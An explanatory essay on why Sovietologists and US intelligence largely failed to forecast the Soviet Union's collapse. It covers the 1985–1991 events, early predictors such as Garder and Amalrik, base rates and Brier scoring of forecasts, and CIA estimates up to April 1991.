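# Why experts failed to foresee the Soviet collapse, and what that implies for forecasting institutional rupture

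## The Soviet Union, its collapse and those who studied it

The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, or Soviet Union, was a communist state that occupied most of the former Russian Empire from December 1922 until December 1991. After the Second World War it was one of the world's two superpowers, and in the late 1980s it still had about five million men under arms. Yet it broke up within seven years of a routine change of leader, without a foreign invasion. Most specialists in Sovietology, the academic and governmental study of the Soviet Union, had not expected this. Their failure has become a standard example in arguments about whether anyone can forecast the breakdown of a large institution.

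### How the Soviet state worked

The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union alone. The Supreme Soviet of the USSR (1977), the country's nominal parliament, adopted a constitution whose Article 6 made the party the "leading and guiding force" of society. In 1990, Deseret News' *Article 6 is key to communist rule* gave the usual reading, that this ruled out any rival party. The Politburo, a small committee under a general secretary, led the party. Under a principle called "democratic centralism", lower bodies had to carry out the decisions of higher ones, so an order could pass from the Politburo through republic, region and city to a single factory. The party also controlled the army, the police, the courts, the press and the KGB, the security service. The dictatorship continued after mass terror ended with Stalin's death in 1953.

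The state owned the land, the banks and nearly all industry, and ran them by plan. The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, set output targets for the whole country. According to the Country Studies volume on Russia, regional planners then refined the targets until every enterprise and farm had its own, on the assumption that supply and demand would balance if each unit met its plan. Prices played little part in this process and hardly changed for decades.

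On paper the country was a federation. Article 72 of the *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Supreme Soviet of the USSR, 1977) gave each of the fifteen republics the right "freely to secede". Article 73 reserved defence, the budget, prices and the economic plan for the central government, and Article 74 gave union law precedence over conflicting republic law. In practice the party made the decisions in Moscow, and republic leaders answered to it. But each republic had its own borders, government and parliament, which would matter a great deal once the party gave up control.

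The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe through local Communist parties and a military alliance, the Warsaw Pact. In 1968, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a reforming government. Western writers called the policy behind the invasion the Brezhnev doctrine, after Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader at the time. Under this policy, a country that had become communist had to stay communist.

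### From Gorbachev's appointment to the dissolution

The historian David Hoffmann, in *The Soviet Collapse*, recalls that in 1985 the Soviet Union looked as if it would last forever. *At Cold War's End* is a US Central Intelligence Agency collection of papers that the agency declassified in 1999. Its editor, Benjamin Fischer, describes the Soviet economy as stagnant but not in crisis, and says most observers expected it to "muddle through" for another decade or two.

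Within hours of the death of the general secretary, Konstantin Chernenko, in March 1985, the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, its youngest member, to replace him. The Harvard scholar Mark Kramer (2025), in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, writes that Gorbachev nearly lost to an older rival, Viktor Grishin, and that he did not take office intending radical political change. Gorbachev began with a drive to speed up the economy, and Kramer doubts that he would have gone much further if it had worked.

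It did not work, and Gorbachev widened the programme. *Perestroika*, "restructuring", came to include laws that allowed private business. *Glasnost*, "openness", let journalists and scholars discuss Stalin's crimes and then the founding ideas of the state. In mid-1988 the party began to give up its dominant position, and Gorbachev persuaded it to accept a new national assembly, the Congress of People's Deputies. That December he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet ground forces by half a million men.

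Soviet voters elected the new Congress on 26 March 1989, in the first partly free election in more than seventy years. They rejected many Communist candidates. Popular fronts swept the Baltic republics, and Boris Yeltsin, who had lost his post as Moscow party chief in 1987, won 90 per cent of the vote in the city.

Poland moved faster. Its government had opened "round-table" talks in February with Solidarity, the outlawed trade union, and in April it legalised Solidarity and let it compete for 35 per cent of the seats in the lower house and all of those in the upper. Solidarity won by a landslide on 4 June, and by late August Poland had Eastern Europe's first non-Communist government since 1948. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, East Germans crossed the Berlin Wall on 9 November, and before the end of the year the Communists had lost power in Czechoslovakia and, with bloodshed,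 in Romania. Gorbachev sent no troops to stop any of this. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote that communism took ten years to disappear in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia.

Sergei Tarasenko, an aide to the Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, later said that when they heard the Polish result, both men understood that the Soviet Union itself would break up, starting with the Baltics. Hindsight may have shaped this memory, but the Baltic republics had already begun to challenge the union's authority. Estonia had declared "sovereignty" in November 1988, meaning that its own laws took precedence over the union's, the reverse of Article 74. Lithuania and Latvia did the same in 1989. On 11 March 1990 Lithuania declared independence. Gorbachev called this illegal and cut off the republic's oil and gas in April. Russia, the largest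 republic and home to the union's capital, declared sovereignty on 12 June. Ukraine followed in July, and by the end of October so had Belorussia, Kazakhstan and several others.

In January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television station in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and killed at least fifteen people, according to the CIA chronology. The independence movements carried on. In March a large majority voted to preserve the union in a referendum that six republics boycotted. In April Gorbachev began negotiating a looser union treaty with the leaders of the other nine. Yeltsin won the presidency of Russia in June.

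On 18 August the defence minister, the interior minister, the head of the KGB and the vice-president, among others, moved to stop the treaty. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Yeltsin organised resistance, crowds filled the streets of Moscow and Leningrad, and the coup failed within days. On 24 August Gorbachev resigned as head of the party, and five days later the Supreme Soviet halted the party's activity across the country. Ukraine, Belorussia, Moldova, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan declared independence between 24 and 31 August.

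Ukrainians confirmed their declaration of independence by an overwhelming vote on 1 December 1991. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement to replace the Soviet Union with a loose Commonwealth of Independent States. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

### Three endings, not one

Kramer divides the Soviet collapse into the end of the Soviet *system*, by which he means party rule and everything that depended on it, and the end of the Soviet *state*, the union of republics. The planned economy needs a separate end date, because parts of it outlived both in Russia.

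Party rule ended first. The party lost its legal monopoly on 13 March 1990, when the Congress amended Article 6 of the constitution, and it lost the rest of its power in the last days of August 1991.

The Soviet Union ended in December 1991, but Kramer argues that it could have outlived the Communist Party. It would have had a new name ("Union of Sovereign States" was one proposal) and fewer members, with the Baltic republics, Moldova and Georgia most likely to leave. He notes that the Central Asian governments wanted to keep the union and that Yeltsin hoped to preserve it under Russian leadership until the Ukrainian vote left him little choice. Fischer reads Yeltsin differently, arguing that ending the union was a way to finish off Gorbachev, who had no other base of power left. The referendum and the treaty talks show that a smaller union was still possible in the summer of 1991, but not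 how long it would have lasted.

The end of the planned economy is the hardest to date. By April 1991 CIA analysts thought that central planning had already broken down and that republics and towns were bartering goods instead. By the middle of the year, according to TASS's *Key facts about the '90s price liberalization in Russia* (2016), the Soviet government had no money left to subsidise its fixed prices. The IMF's *Price Liberalization in Russia* (1992) traces the first steps of decontrol to early 1991, but Yeltsin did not free most prices until 2 January 1992, after the union had dissolved. The cost of living for an average person at least trebled, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, although the prices of milk, bread and fuel were still controlled. The economists Sachs and Lipton, in *Prospects for Russia's Economic Reforms*, found that almost all the central operations of the command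 economy stopped within eight months. That puts the end of planning in Russia in the summer of 1992; other republics followed their own timetables.

A forecast could therefore be right about one ending and wrong about the next. Suppose a specialist had predicted in 1988 that the party would lose its monopoly within three years and that a looser union would outlive it. The first prediction would have been impressively accurate, but the second would have been wrong. An economist who expected planning to fail first and bring down the party would have foreseen both failures, but in the wrong order. In the late 1970s the French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse correctly suggested that the union might split along the borders of its republics. But she expected the pressure to come from the growing Muslim populations of Central Asia, where, as Kramer notes, no separatist movement appeared. Russia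 and Ukraine had no part in her prediction.

### The observers

The best-known observers were the university Sovietologists, most of them political scientists and historians in the United States and Western Europe. The important archives were closed, and they had little reliable information on how leaders reached decisions. Kramer adds that few of them knew much about the non-Russian republics, or about Russia outside Moscow and one or two other large cities. This gap turned out to be serious because the country broke up along republic lines.

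Economists had the narrower task of estimating how much the Soviet Union produced and how fast its output grew. The CIA had worked steadily on this since the 1950s and was reporting falling growth rates from the 1960s. The Communist Party's Central Committee regularly translated the agency's published studies of the Soviet economy, then classified the translations. Fischer calls the overall record mixed but mostly good, but his verdict calls for some caution because he was a CIA historian writing about the CIA.

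Intelligence analysts also studied politics and the armed forces, and they had secret sources. The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis did much of this work under its own name. National Intelligence Estimates, by contrast, were written for the president and senior officials, and all the American intelligence agencies had to agree on a common view or record their dissent. Which kind of paper a later writer quotes matters because the office and the wider intelligence community sometimes disagreed, including in the months before the coup.

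Dissidents and émigrés knew the system from the inside and could describe what no official would admit and no foreign visitor would see. But they had also suffered for opposing the regime. The most prominent dissident, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, spent almost seven years in internal exile before Gorbachev telephoned him in December 1986 to say he could go home. Western readers could always dismiss such people's gloomy forecasts about the regime as wishful thinking.

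### Rupture, precondition and trigger

An *institutional rupture* is a fast, hard-to-reverse loss of the rules and chains of authority by which a state or other major institution works. The Soviet Union in 1991 fits this definition closely. In January the army had to send paratroops into seven republics to enforce the draft. Republics withheld payments to Moscow. In August the heads of the army, the police and the KGB jointly gave orders but could not get the country to obey. Their attempt to reverse the loss of authority sped it up. By 4 November the republics' leaders and what remained of the central government had abolished every union ministry except those for defence, foreign affairs, railways, electric power and nuclear power.

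A change of leader is different from an institutional rupture. When Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko in March 1985, the same Politburo still led the same party, and orders still went down the same chain of command.

Gradual decline is not a rupture either, because an institution can perform worse year after year and still keep its authority. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1960s, but in the early 1980s planners still set factories' targets and republic leaders still followed Moscow's orders.

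Negotiated reform is harder to distinguish from rupture, because it can change just as much. At the Polish round table the Communists agreed to share power, and within months they had lost far more of it than they intended. But the government legalised its opponents, held the promised election and handed over office under rules both sides had accepted, so authority passed to new people without a break. The union treaty might have become a Soviet counterpart, but the coup came just before it was due to be signed.

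A *precondition* is a lasting weakness that makes a rupture possible, and a *trigger* is the event that sets it off. The republics, with their ready-made borders and governments, were a precondition for the break-up of the union. The August coup was the trigger for the ban on the party and for six declarations of independence in eight days. For the final dissolution, Kramer points to a later trigger, the Ukrainian vote of 1 December. The trigger therefore depends on which of the three endings is being explained. A precondition can also exist for a very long time without leading to a rupture. The constitution included a right to secede throughout the years when the Soviet Union looked permanent, but no republic's leaders were in a position to use it.

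## What it takes to have foreseen a collapse

People predicted the end of the Soviet Union for most of its existence. In the summer of 1941, the US War Department estimated that it would hold out against the German army for only one to three months. With so many predictions on record, some were bound to look good after 1991, and anyone searching in hindsight can find them. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) collects many, and reports that six of the fourteen contributors to a 1969 book on the Soviet future took collapse seriously as a possibility, though not an immediate one. Whether that counts as foresight depends on what we require of a forecast.

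### Four tests

A forecast of collapse should name an event, a period, a mechanism and a probability. "Communism will fail" is too vague to be right or wrong, because party rule, the union and the planned economy ended at different times. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, since every state ends eventually. The mechanism is the series of steps that lead from the present to the collapse. Getting it right is the best evidence that the forecaster was not just guessing, and readers can watch for the steps in the meantime. A forecaster who writes "could" or "may well" instead of giving a probability can claim credit if the collapse happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

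These tests are perhaps too strict for social science. Following the sociologist Daniel Bell, Lipset and Bence distinguish slow social processes, which a scholar can chart, from the decisions of rulers, which depend on accident and folly. On this view, it would have been unfair to expect a Sovietologist to predict what Gorbachev would do. Lipset and Bence would have settled for a description of the country in the 1980s that left room for what happened. That standard is reasonable for scholarship, but it is much less useful to a government that has to decide what to do this year, and it cannot distinguish a good forecaster from one who ruled nothing out.

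### The early predictors

Michel Garder, a retired French colonel of Russian birth, came closer than most to a complete forecast. Garder (1965), in *Agonia rezymu w ZSSR*, the Polish edition of his book, described the regime as a materialist theocracy that had been dying since the party removed its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1964. He expected it to end around 1970, reasoning that Stalin's heirs had needed eleven years to shake the system, so Khrushchev's heirs would need about half as long to finish it off. In one sentence of the Polish edition, the agony "easily" outlasts 1970, but this contradicts the argument around it and is probably a slip. Garder's French text, republished as *L'Agonie du regime sovietique* (2021), also places the critical period around 1970.

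Garder predicted the mechanism of the collapse well. He expected the leaders to split and the losing faction to carry its fight from the party's Central Committee to the Supreme Soviet. No one had authority over both bodies, so no one could settle a dispute between them. Government officials would then join with technical specialists, and perhaps part of the security police, to take over the state and dissolve the party from above. He thought the regime might end in the name of the soviets, the elected councils, and that part of the country might break away. In 1990 and 1991 power did move from party committees to elected assemblies, and Yeltsin used the Russian parliament as his base against Gorbachev. But Garder expected the Eastern European regimes to fall after Moscow, and they fell first. The head of the KGB also joined the coup instead of the reformers.

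Garder's date for the collapse was wrong by 21 years. In a talk after the August coup, republished as *Extrait du Bulletin : Union ou désunion soviétique* (2021), he called this the only flaw in his diagnosis. He said he had underrated hatred of the regime's enemies, which had kept the system going until 1987. That explanation could account for a delay of any length. The error was also serious, because a government that believed him in 1965 would have spent the 1970s preparing for a collapse that was still two decades away.

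Andrei Amalrik, a dissident historian whom the authorities had already exiled to Siberia, chose his date even more loosely. He first had 1980 in mind because it was a round number, but a friend suggested 1984, after George Orwell's novel. His essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* reached Western readers in 1969 and 1970. According to Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future*, he expected internal upheaval and war with China to destroy the country. Reviewers read his timetable slightly differently. Kirkus Reviews (1970) put the start of the war in 1975 or 1980, while Reeve, in *New Notes from Underground*, had it fully under way by 1980 and the empire gone by 1985.

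Amalrik predicted that a war with China would draw the Soviet army to the Far East. Germany would then reunite, Eastern Europe would break away, and nationalist movements would pull the republics apart. The war never happened, but the rest is a fair outline of 1989 to 1991. Amalrik had identified the preconditions but got the trigger wrong. The political scientist Charles King has suggested that the Soviet war in Afghanistan took the place of the war with China, since it too was long, exhausting and badly led. This comparison is generous, because Afghanistan did not draw Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe as Amalrik expected the war with China to do, and people who look hard enough can find a substitute for almost any predicted trigger that fails to occur.

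Two French writers relied on population figures. One of them, Emmanuel Todd, then in his mid-twenties, noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising, which is rare in an industrial country. In *La chute finale* (1976) he combined this with trade data and other signs of decay, and predicted that badly executed reforms would lead the non-Russian republics to secede, which is close to what happened. He expected the system to collapse within ten, twenty or thirty years, and it lasted fifteen. A range that wide is easy to hit, but he claimed no more precision than the evidence could support. The American demographer Murray Feshbach, as Lipset and Bence recount, assembled similar evidence on infant deaths and shrinking adult lifespans from Soviet sources, so the warning signs were available to any specialist who looked for them.

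Hélène Carrère d'Encausse based her argument in *L'Empire éclaté* (1978) on birth rates, which were high in the Muslim republics and low among the Russians who held most of the top posts. She was right about the republic borders but wrong about Central Asia, and she gave no firm date or probability for the break-up.

Around 1980, the American sociologist Randall Collins set out a geopolitical theory that states expand while they have more resources than their neighbours and enemies on few sides, and decline when they take on more territory than they have the resources to defend. *On collapse of USSR*, a message to a scholarly mailing list, adds that a regime defeated in distant wars loses its legitimacy at home. Collins wrote that the chance of "extensive decline" would become "very high before the 21st century". He argued that once central power broke down, Moscow would lose the Baltic,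 Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Lipset and Bence say he had trouble getting this into academic journals, and it finally appeared in his own book of essays in 1986.

Collins does well on the event and the period, and "very high" is at least an attempt at a probability. His mechanism is more doubtful as an explanation of the collapse. Sanderson (1995) confirmed on a scholarly mailing list that Collins had made the prediction before 1990, but thought it might have been luck. Collins (1999), in *Macrohistory*, presents revolutions as starting at the top, with the state's money troubles. This fits 1991 fairly well, since the Soviet Union had certainly taken on more than it could pay for. But no foreign army defeated the Soviet Union at home, and several republics declared sovereignty while the central government was still in place. Still, few theorists were thinking along these lines.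 Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu. Randall Collins versus Leszek Nowak*, quotes Achim Siegel's observation that even in early 1989 only a few could imagine where events in Eastern Europe might lead.

The American diplomat George Kennan is the hardest to judge. In his 1947 article on containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion without war, he argued that steady pressure would lead to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". That forecast is too broad, because it would have been just as right if Gorbachev's reforms had succeeded and a milder Soviet Union still existed. The same article is much more specific about how a collapse could happen. Kennan wrote that if anything ever disrupted the unity of the party, Soviet Russia might change overnight from one of the strongest national societies to one of the weakest. This conditional forecast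 gives no date or probability, but it describes August 1991 better than most of what specialists were writing in 1985.

The newspaper columnist Bernard Levin gave the most vivid account of the mechanism. Lipset and Bence relate that in the London *Times* in September 1977, he predicted that officials who looked loyal but had privately stopped believing would rise to the Politburo, recognise one another and change everything. He said it was pointless to guess the date, then proposed 14 July 1989 "for neatness' sake". He also predicted that there would be no barricades, but they went up in Moscow in August 1991.

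None of these writers put a number on the chance of collapse, and official American estimates also mostly expressed likelihood in words. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist and former US national security adviser, was a rare exception. In 1989 he gave slightly better than even odds that some form of communism would still exist in the Soviet Union in 2017.

### The forecaster who predicts collapse every year

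A forecaster who predicts collapse every year will be right once if it ever comes. Afterwards people remember only the last prediction. Judging such a forecaster requires the whole record, including cases where the state survived.

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. He predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five years, perhaps ten. His reasons were plausible. State banks were full of bad loans, state companies were losing money, and entry to the World Trade Organization would expose both to competition. At the end of 2011 he conceded that the Communist Party was still in power past his deadline, but said he was off by only a year and that it would fall in 2012. In December 2026 it still governs China. If it fell next year, Chang would no doubt receive some credit, but anyone who had acted on his book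 would have been wrong for a quarter of a century.

Igor Panarin, a Russian political scientist and former KGB analyst, made a forecast that was more clearly specified but less accurate. In 1998 he told a conference in Austria that the United States would break into six parts in 2010. He predicted that economic trouble, mass immigration and moral decline would cause a civil war, rich states would withhold money from Washington, and foreign powers would take over the parts, with Alaska going to Russia. This scenario resembles 1991, when republics had withheld payments from Moscow. In late 2008 he put the chances at 55 to 45. The breakup did not happen, and because Panarin had specified an event, a period, a mechanism and a probability, everyone could see that his forecast was wrong.

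Strictly speaking, no single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 1, and Panarin allowed a 45 per cent chance that nothing would happen. His 55 per cent was flawed because it had so little to do with how often such things happen.

### Base rates and hazards

When American specialists discussed Garder's book in 1967, the Yale political scientist Frederick Barghoorn objected that great revolutions are very rare and that successful political systems adapt. He was appealing to a *base rate*, which is how often a given kind of event happens in a defined set of comparable cases. For example, 50 states observed over 20 years give 1,000 country-years. If 20 of those country-years contain a rupture, the base rate is 2 per cent a year.

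The difficulty is choosing which cases to compare. In 1985 no state with nuclear weapons had ever dissolved, so on that comparison the Soviet Union looked very safe. But a forecaster could also have compared it with the other multinational land empires of modern Europe, the Ottoman, Habsburg and Romanov, which all broke down within a few years of one another during and after the First World War. Barghoorn's sort of comparison gave the right answer for the next two decades and then the wrong one. A forecaster can start with a base rate but still has to say what makes the present case different.

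A *hazard* is the probability that an event happens in a given period, if it has not happened already. It is hard to judge intuitively how small hazards add up. If the hazard of collapse is 2 per cent every year, the chance of surviving one year is 98 per cent, and the chance of surviving 25 years in a row is 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 60 per cent. The chance of collapse within those 25 years is therefore about 40 per cent.

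An analyst in 1966 could have believed, without contradiction, that the Soviet Union would almost certainly last another year and that it had a fair chance of collapsing by 1991. The analyst would have used the first belief at work. It would have been right every year until the last, and each success would have made the second belief feel less necessary. The same arithmetic can make a permanent pessimist look foresighted. Someone who predicts collapse within five years, and repeats the prediction every five years, has about a 10 per cent chance of being right each time, but a 40 per cent chance of being right at some point over 25 years.

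Real hazards change over time. The Soviet Union was surely in more danger in the summer of 1991 than in the summer of 1975, and a good forecaster's estimate of the risk should have risen in between.

### Scoring a forecast

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so researchers who measure the accuracy of political experts collect them by the thousand. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always quotes the base rate may be perfectly calibrated while never noticing that one country is in more trouble than another.

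The *Brier score*, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Brzezinski gave Soviet communism slightly better than even odds of surviving to 2017, a forecast that scores a little over 0.25, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent.

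Now suppose there are five periods of equal length, with a collapse only in the fifth. Three forecasters never change their estimates of the probability of collapse. A fourth starts at 5 per cent and raises the estimate as the state weakens.

| Forecast for each period | Squared errors added up | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 4 × 0.81 + 0.01 = 3.25 | 0.65 |
| 0% every time | 4 × 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
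| 10% every time | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.215 | 0.04 |

The pessimist who always said 90 per cent predicted the collapse but still has by far the worst score, because of the four false alarms. Always saying 0 per cent scores much better, even though it misses the only event in the series, and always saying 10 per cent improves on that by only 0.03. The forecaster who changed the probability at the right time gains much more. Garder and Amalrik gave no probabilities to revise, although Amalrik did revise his timetable as 1984 approached.

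The Brier score, oddly, rates a forecaster who saw no chance of collapse almost the same as one who was sensibly cautious. It penalises a false alarm and a miss of the same size equally. People who use forecasts cannot treat the two errors as equal, because a miss can do far more harm. The Soviet collapse in 1991 left nuclear weapons on the territory of four new states.

Suppose that a government can prepare for a collapse at a cost of $1 billion per period, and that a collapse without preparation would cost it $50 billion. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse is above 2 per cent. A government that listens to the 10 per cent forecaster prepares in all five periods and spends $5 billion. A government that listens to the pessimist spends the same amount, despite the pessimist's very poor score. A government that trusts the 0 per cent forecaster never prepares and loses $50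 billion when the collapse comes in the fifth period.

Following a pessimistic forecast can be expensive. If preparation costs $20 billion a period, the government that follows the 90 per cent forecast spends $100 billion over five periods to avoid a $50 billion loss, and would have been better off not preparing.

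## What American intelligence told its government

After 1991, many Americans concluded that their intelligence agencies had failed. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote that year that no one should gloss over "the enormity of this failure". Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, had claimed in 1990 that the agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring", and in 1995 he introduced a bill to abolish the CIA.

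Defenders of the intelligence agencies rely on papers that the CIA began to declassify in the early 1990s. Bruce Berkowitz, who had started his career at the CIA, studied them with Jeffrey Richelson, a researcher who collected such documents. In *The CIA Vindicated* (The National Interest, 1995), they concluded that the agencies had predicted the collapse after all.

Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, divided the task into three levels of warning. Long-range warning, five to ten years ahead, meant noticing that the economy was slowing and working out why it would struggle to recover, so that elected leaders had time to change strategy. Intermediate warning, one to five years ahead, meant describing how a crisis might develop and comparing the likelihood of each path, so that a president could adjust policy within a term. Immediate warning, a year or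 less ahead, meant identifying the conditions, or "gates", that events would have to pass through before the collapse, and telling the government when they had done so. Under this scheme, analysts can fully succeed at long-range warning by spotting decline, which is much easier to see than collapse.

### Five to ten years ahead

In July 1977 the CIA warned in *Soviet Economic Problems and Prospects* that the Soviet economy was running out of room to grow by adding workers and machines, as it had for a generation. The agency thought it "almost inevitable" that growth would fall in the 1980s, to between 2 and 3.5 per cent a year.

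Economists had worked out the reasoning over the previous decade, as Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, shows. Output grows when there are more workers, when there is more capital (machines and buildings), or when both become more productive. A country that invests a fixed share of its income cannot make its capital grow faster than its income for long, because investment then grows only as fast as income does. Suppose that 1 per cent more capital raises output by *a* per cent. If *g* is the growth of output, *n* the growth of the workforce and *p* the growth of productivity, then in the long run

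*g* = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *n* + *p*, which gives *g* = *n* + *p* / (1 − *a*).

Demographers expected the Soviet working-age population to grow by about 1 per cent a year between 1970 and 1990. If productivity did not rise, economic growth would therefore sink towards 1 per cent, unless planners took an ever larger share of income away from consumers. The CIA estimated that productivity was already falling in the early 1970s.

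The forecast held up well. In 1990 the CIA estimated that growth had averaged 1.8 per cent from 1981 to 1985, just below the forecast range. Trachtenberg (2014) notes in a draft of the same article that most outside specialists had thought the agency too pessimistic when it predicted growth of only 2 per cent.

In 1991 Turner wrote that neither he nor his analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give". But in June 1979 he had told a congressional committee that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". He also wrote that he had never heard a suggestion that many Soviets recognised a systemic problem. But Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to 1989, points out in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that the agency told Congress at each of Turner's four annual hearings that the Soviet leaders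 knew they were in trouble. MacEachin was defending his own work, but anyone can check this point in the public record.

Moynihan's case relied heavily on Turner's article. Berkowitz found that Moynihan cited it repeatedly between 1991 and 2003, but could not find him quoting any intelligence paper. Moynihan was proud of having written in 1979 that the Soviet Union might "blow up". Trachtenberg found the economic data in that 1979 piece so similar to what the CIA was publishing at the time that the agency may have been Moynihan's source.

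Berkowitz partly excuses the critics because many of the documents were still secret. That excuse does not apply to criticism of the CIA's economic analysis, because the agency gave Congress an unclassified report on the Soviet economy every year. In November 1991 a panel of outside economists working for the House intelligence committee found it "hard to believe" that anyone who had read those reports could think they described a boom.

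Moynihan would have been right about an earlier period. In 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Congress that Soviet industry was likely to grow by 8 or 9 per cent a year and that the gap with America could become dangerously narrow by 1970. But in January 1964 the agency announced that Soviet economic growth had slowed sharply, and its analysts never went back to the old view.

In the 1970s, the CIA's long-range analysis did well at recognizing Soviet decline, but nobody at the agency forecast a collapse.

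### One to five years ahead

On 18 November 1985, eight months after Gorbachev took office, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate called *Domestic Stress on the Soviet System*. They listed the country's troubles at length but judged that over the next five years, "and for the foreseeable future", these would not challenge "the system of political control that guarantees Kremlin rule" or threaten the economy with collapse. Matlock (1985), in *Draft National Intelligence Estimate*, a memorandum to the national security adviser, noted that CIA analysts had made the main points to President Reagan in person that week.

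Berkowitz defends this estimate by arguing that the collapse came just after the five years it covered. That is true of the union but not of party rule, since the party lost its legal monopoly on power in March 1990. In November 1990, five years to the month after the estimate, the same agencies wrote that the "old communist order is in its death throes". Berkowitz's example of a real intelligence failure is the CIA's judgement in August 1978 that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary state". The Shah lost power about six months later. The 1985 judgement was almost as unqualified and also wrong, though events took much longer to disprove it. The agencies added that they could not exclude a serious threat to the regime "at some unforeseeable future time", but that caveat is too vague to deserve credit.

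After 1985 the agencies gradually took the possibility of upheaval more seriously. In July 1987 CIA analysts warned that if the party suspected reform was getting out of control, it might sharply reverse the reforms and remove Gorbachev. The plotters of August 1991 tried to do roughly that. A joint estimate later in 1987, which the CIA has since released, described Gorbachev's reforms as potentially the biggest change in Soviet institutions since the late 1920s.

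The December 1988 estimate dealt with the economy. The agencies thought Gorbachev's reforms were not working and would almost certainly bring no marked improvement within five years. They saw the economy's weakness as giving the West bargaining power, but assumed Moscow would not let outsiders touch "the fundamental nature of the Soviet system".

According to the CIA collection that Fischer edited, MacEachin told Congress at about the same time that the agency had "never really looked" at the Soviet Union as a country where pressure for political transformation might be building. He added that if such a study had existed, he would not have published it, because people would have been "calling for my head". This testimony is hard to reconcile with his later defence. His office had in fact written a good deal about popular discontent, but his testimony suggests that an analyst who expected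 the system to break down had good reason to keep quiet.

The most impressive warnings at this range came in 1989. In April CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet Union was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges, and that nationalist movements could "tear the system apart". They described three possible outcomes over five years: Gorbachev would keep control, conservatives would remove him, or radicals would force him out. They saw too many unknowns to say which was most likely. In September they called Gorbachev's long-term chances "doubtful at best". They now expected the most serious challenge to come from ethnic violence and secession. They thought a crackdown was most likely in the Baltic republics and possible later even in Ukraine.

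The other agencies were less worried. In the National Intelligence Estimate of November 1989, which covered the next two years, they judged it most likely that Gorbachev would stay on course and that the turmoil would be manageable without repression severe enough to end reform. They thought it less likely that he would use force to hold the country together. They also expected the crisis to outlast the two years and wrote that Gorbachev's position appeared "relatively secure", according to the key judgements reproduced in Alpha History's *The Soviet system in crisis*.

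The CIA dissented from the majority view. John Helgerson, its deputy director for intelligence, saw "a significant chance" that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events" within the two-year forecast period. By the end of that period, in November 1991, Gorbachev had survived a coup, his party was banned, and most of the union ministries no longer existed. The CIA was right, although "significant" could mean almost any probability.

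Berkowitz quotes the April 1989 warning as "the 1989 NIE" and presents it as the view of the whole intelligence community, but his own footnote identifies it as a CIA paper. The error matters because Turner had argued that any far-sighted analysts lost out to the "corporate view" that reached the president. He was half right about November 1989, when the corporate view was complacent but the agencies printed the CIA's dissent alongside it. The pessimists' warnings also led the White House to set up a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse.

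Estimates of Eastern Europe had a similar weakness. In May 1988 the agencies described three "extreme" possibilities there: popular upheaval, reform that went further than Gorbachev's, and a conservative backlash. All three occurred in some form within two years. But the agencies also expected Gorbachev to send troops as a last resort to preserve party rule, and he never did. Fischer says that the estimates in general were often right about what would happen but wrong about how long it would take.

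The CIA's own analysts did well from 1989 onwards at forecasting one to five years ahead, but the intelligence agencies as a group did poorly.

### The last year

By November 1990 the agencies had caught up with events. Their estimate that month said that the crisis threatened "to tear the country apart", and admitted that they were less certain about the Soviet future than at any time in forty years of writing estimates. They set out four scenarios for the coming year and thought deterioration short of anarchy the most likely, followed by a hopeful scenario they called "light at the end of the tunnel". They considered anarchy and military intervention less likely but possible.

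The leading scenario describes the next nine months fairly well. The coup that followed most resembled military intervention, one of the two scenarios at the bottom of the list. One such surprise does not prove that the ranking was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But a hurried reader might have prepared for the first two scenarios and ignored the others.

On 25 April 1991 George Kolt, who had succeeded MacEachin as head of Soviet analysis, sent the White House a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". He reported the breakdown of central planning and predicted that inflation would at least double, from about 20 per cent. He warned that "explosive events" were increasingly possible, including the assassination of Gorbachev or Yeltsin, or a coup by reactionary leaders who thought it was their last chance. He wrote that military, police and KGB chiefs were already preparing to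 use force. He thought a coup was "far from assured" of succeeding even in the short term, and would probably not stop the democratic forces from prevailing before the end of the decade.

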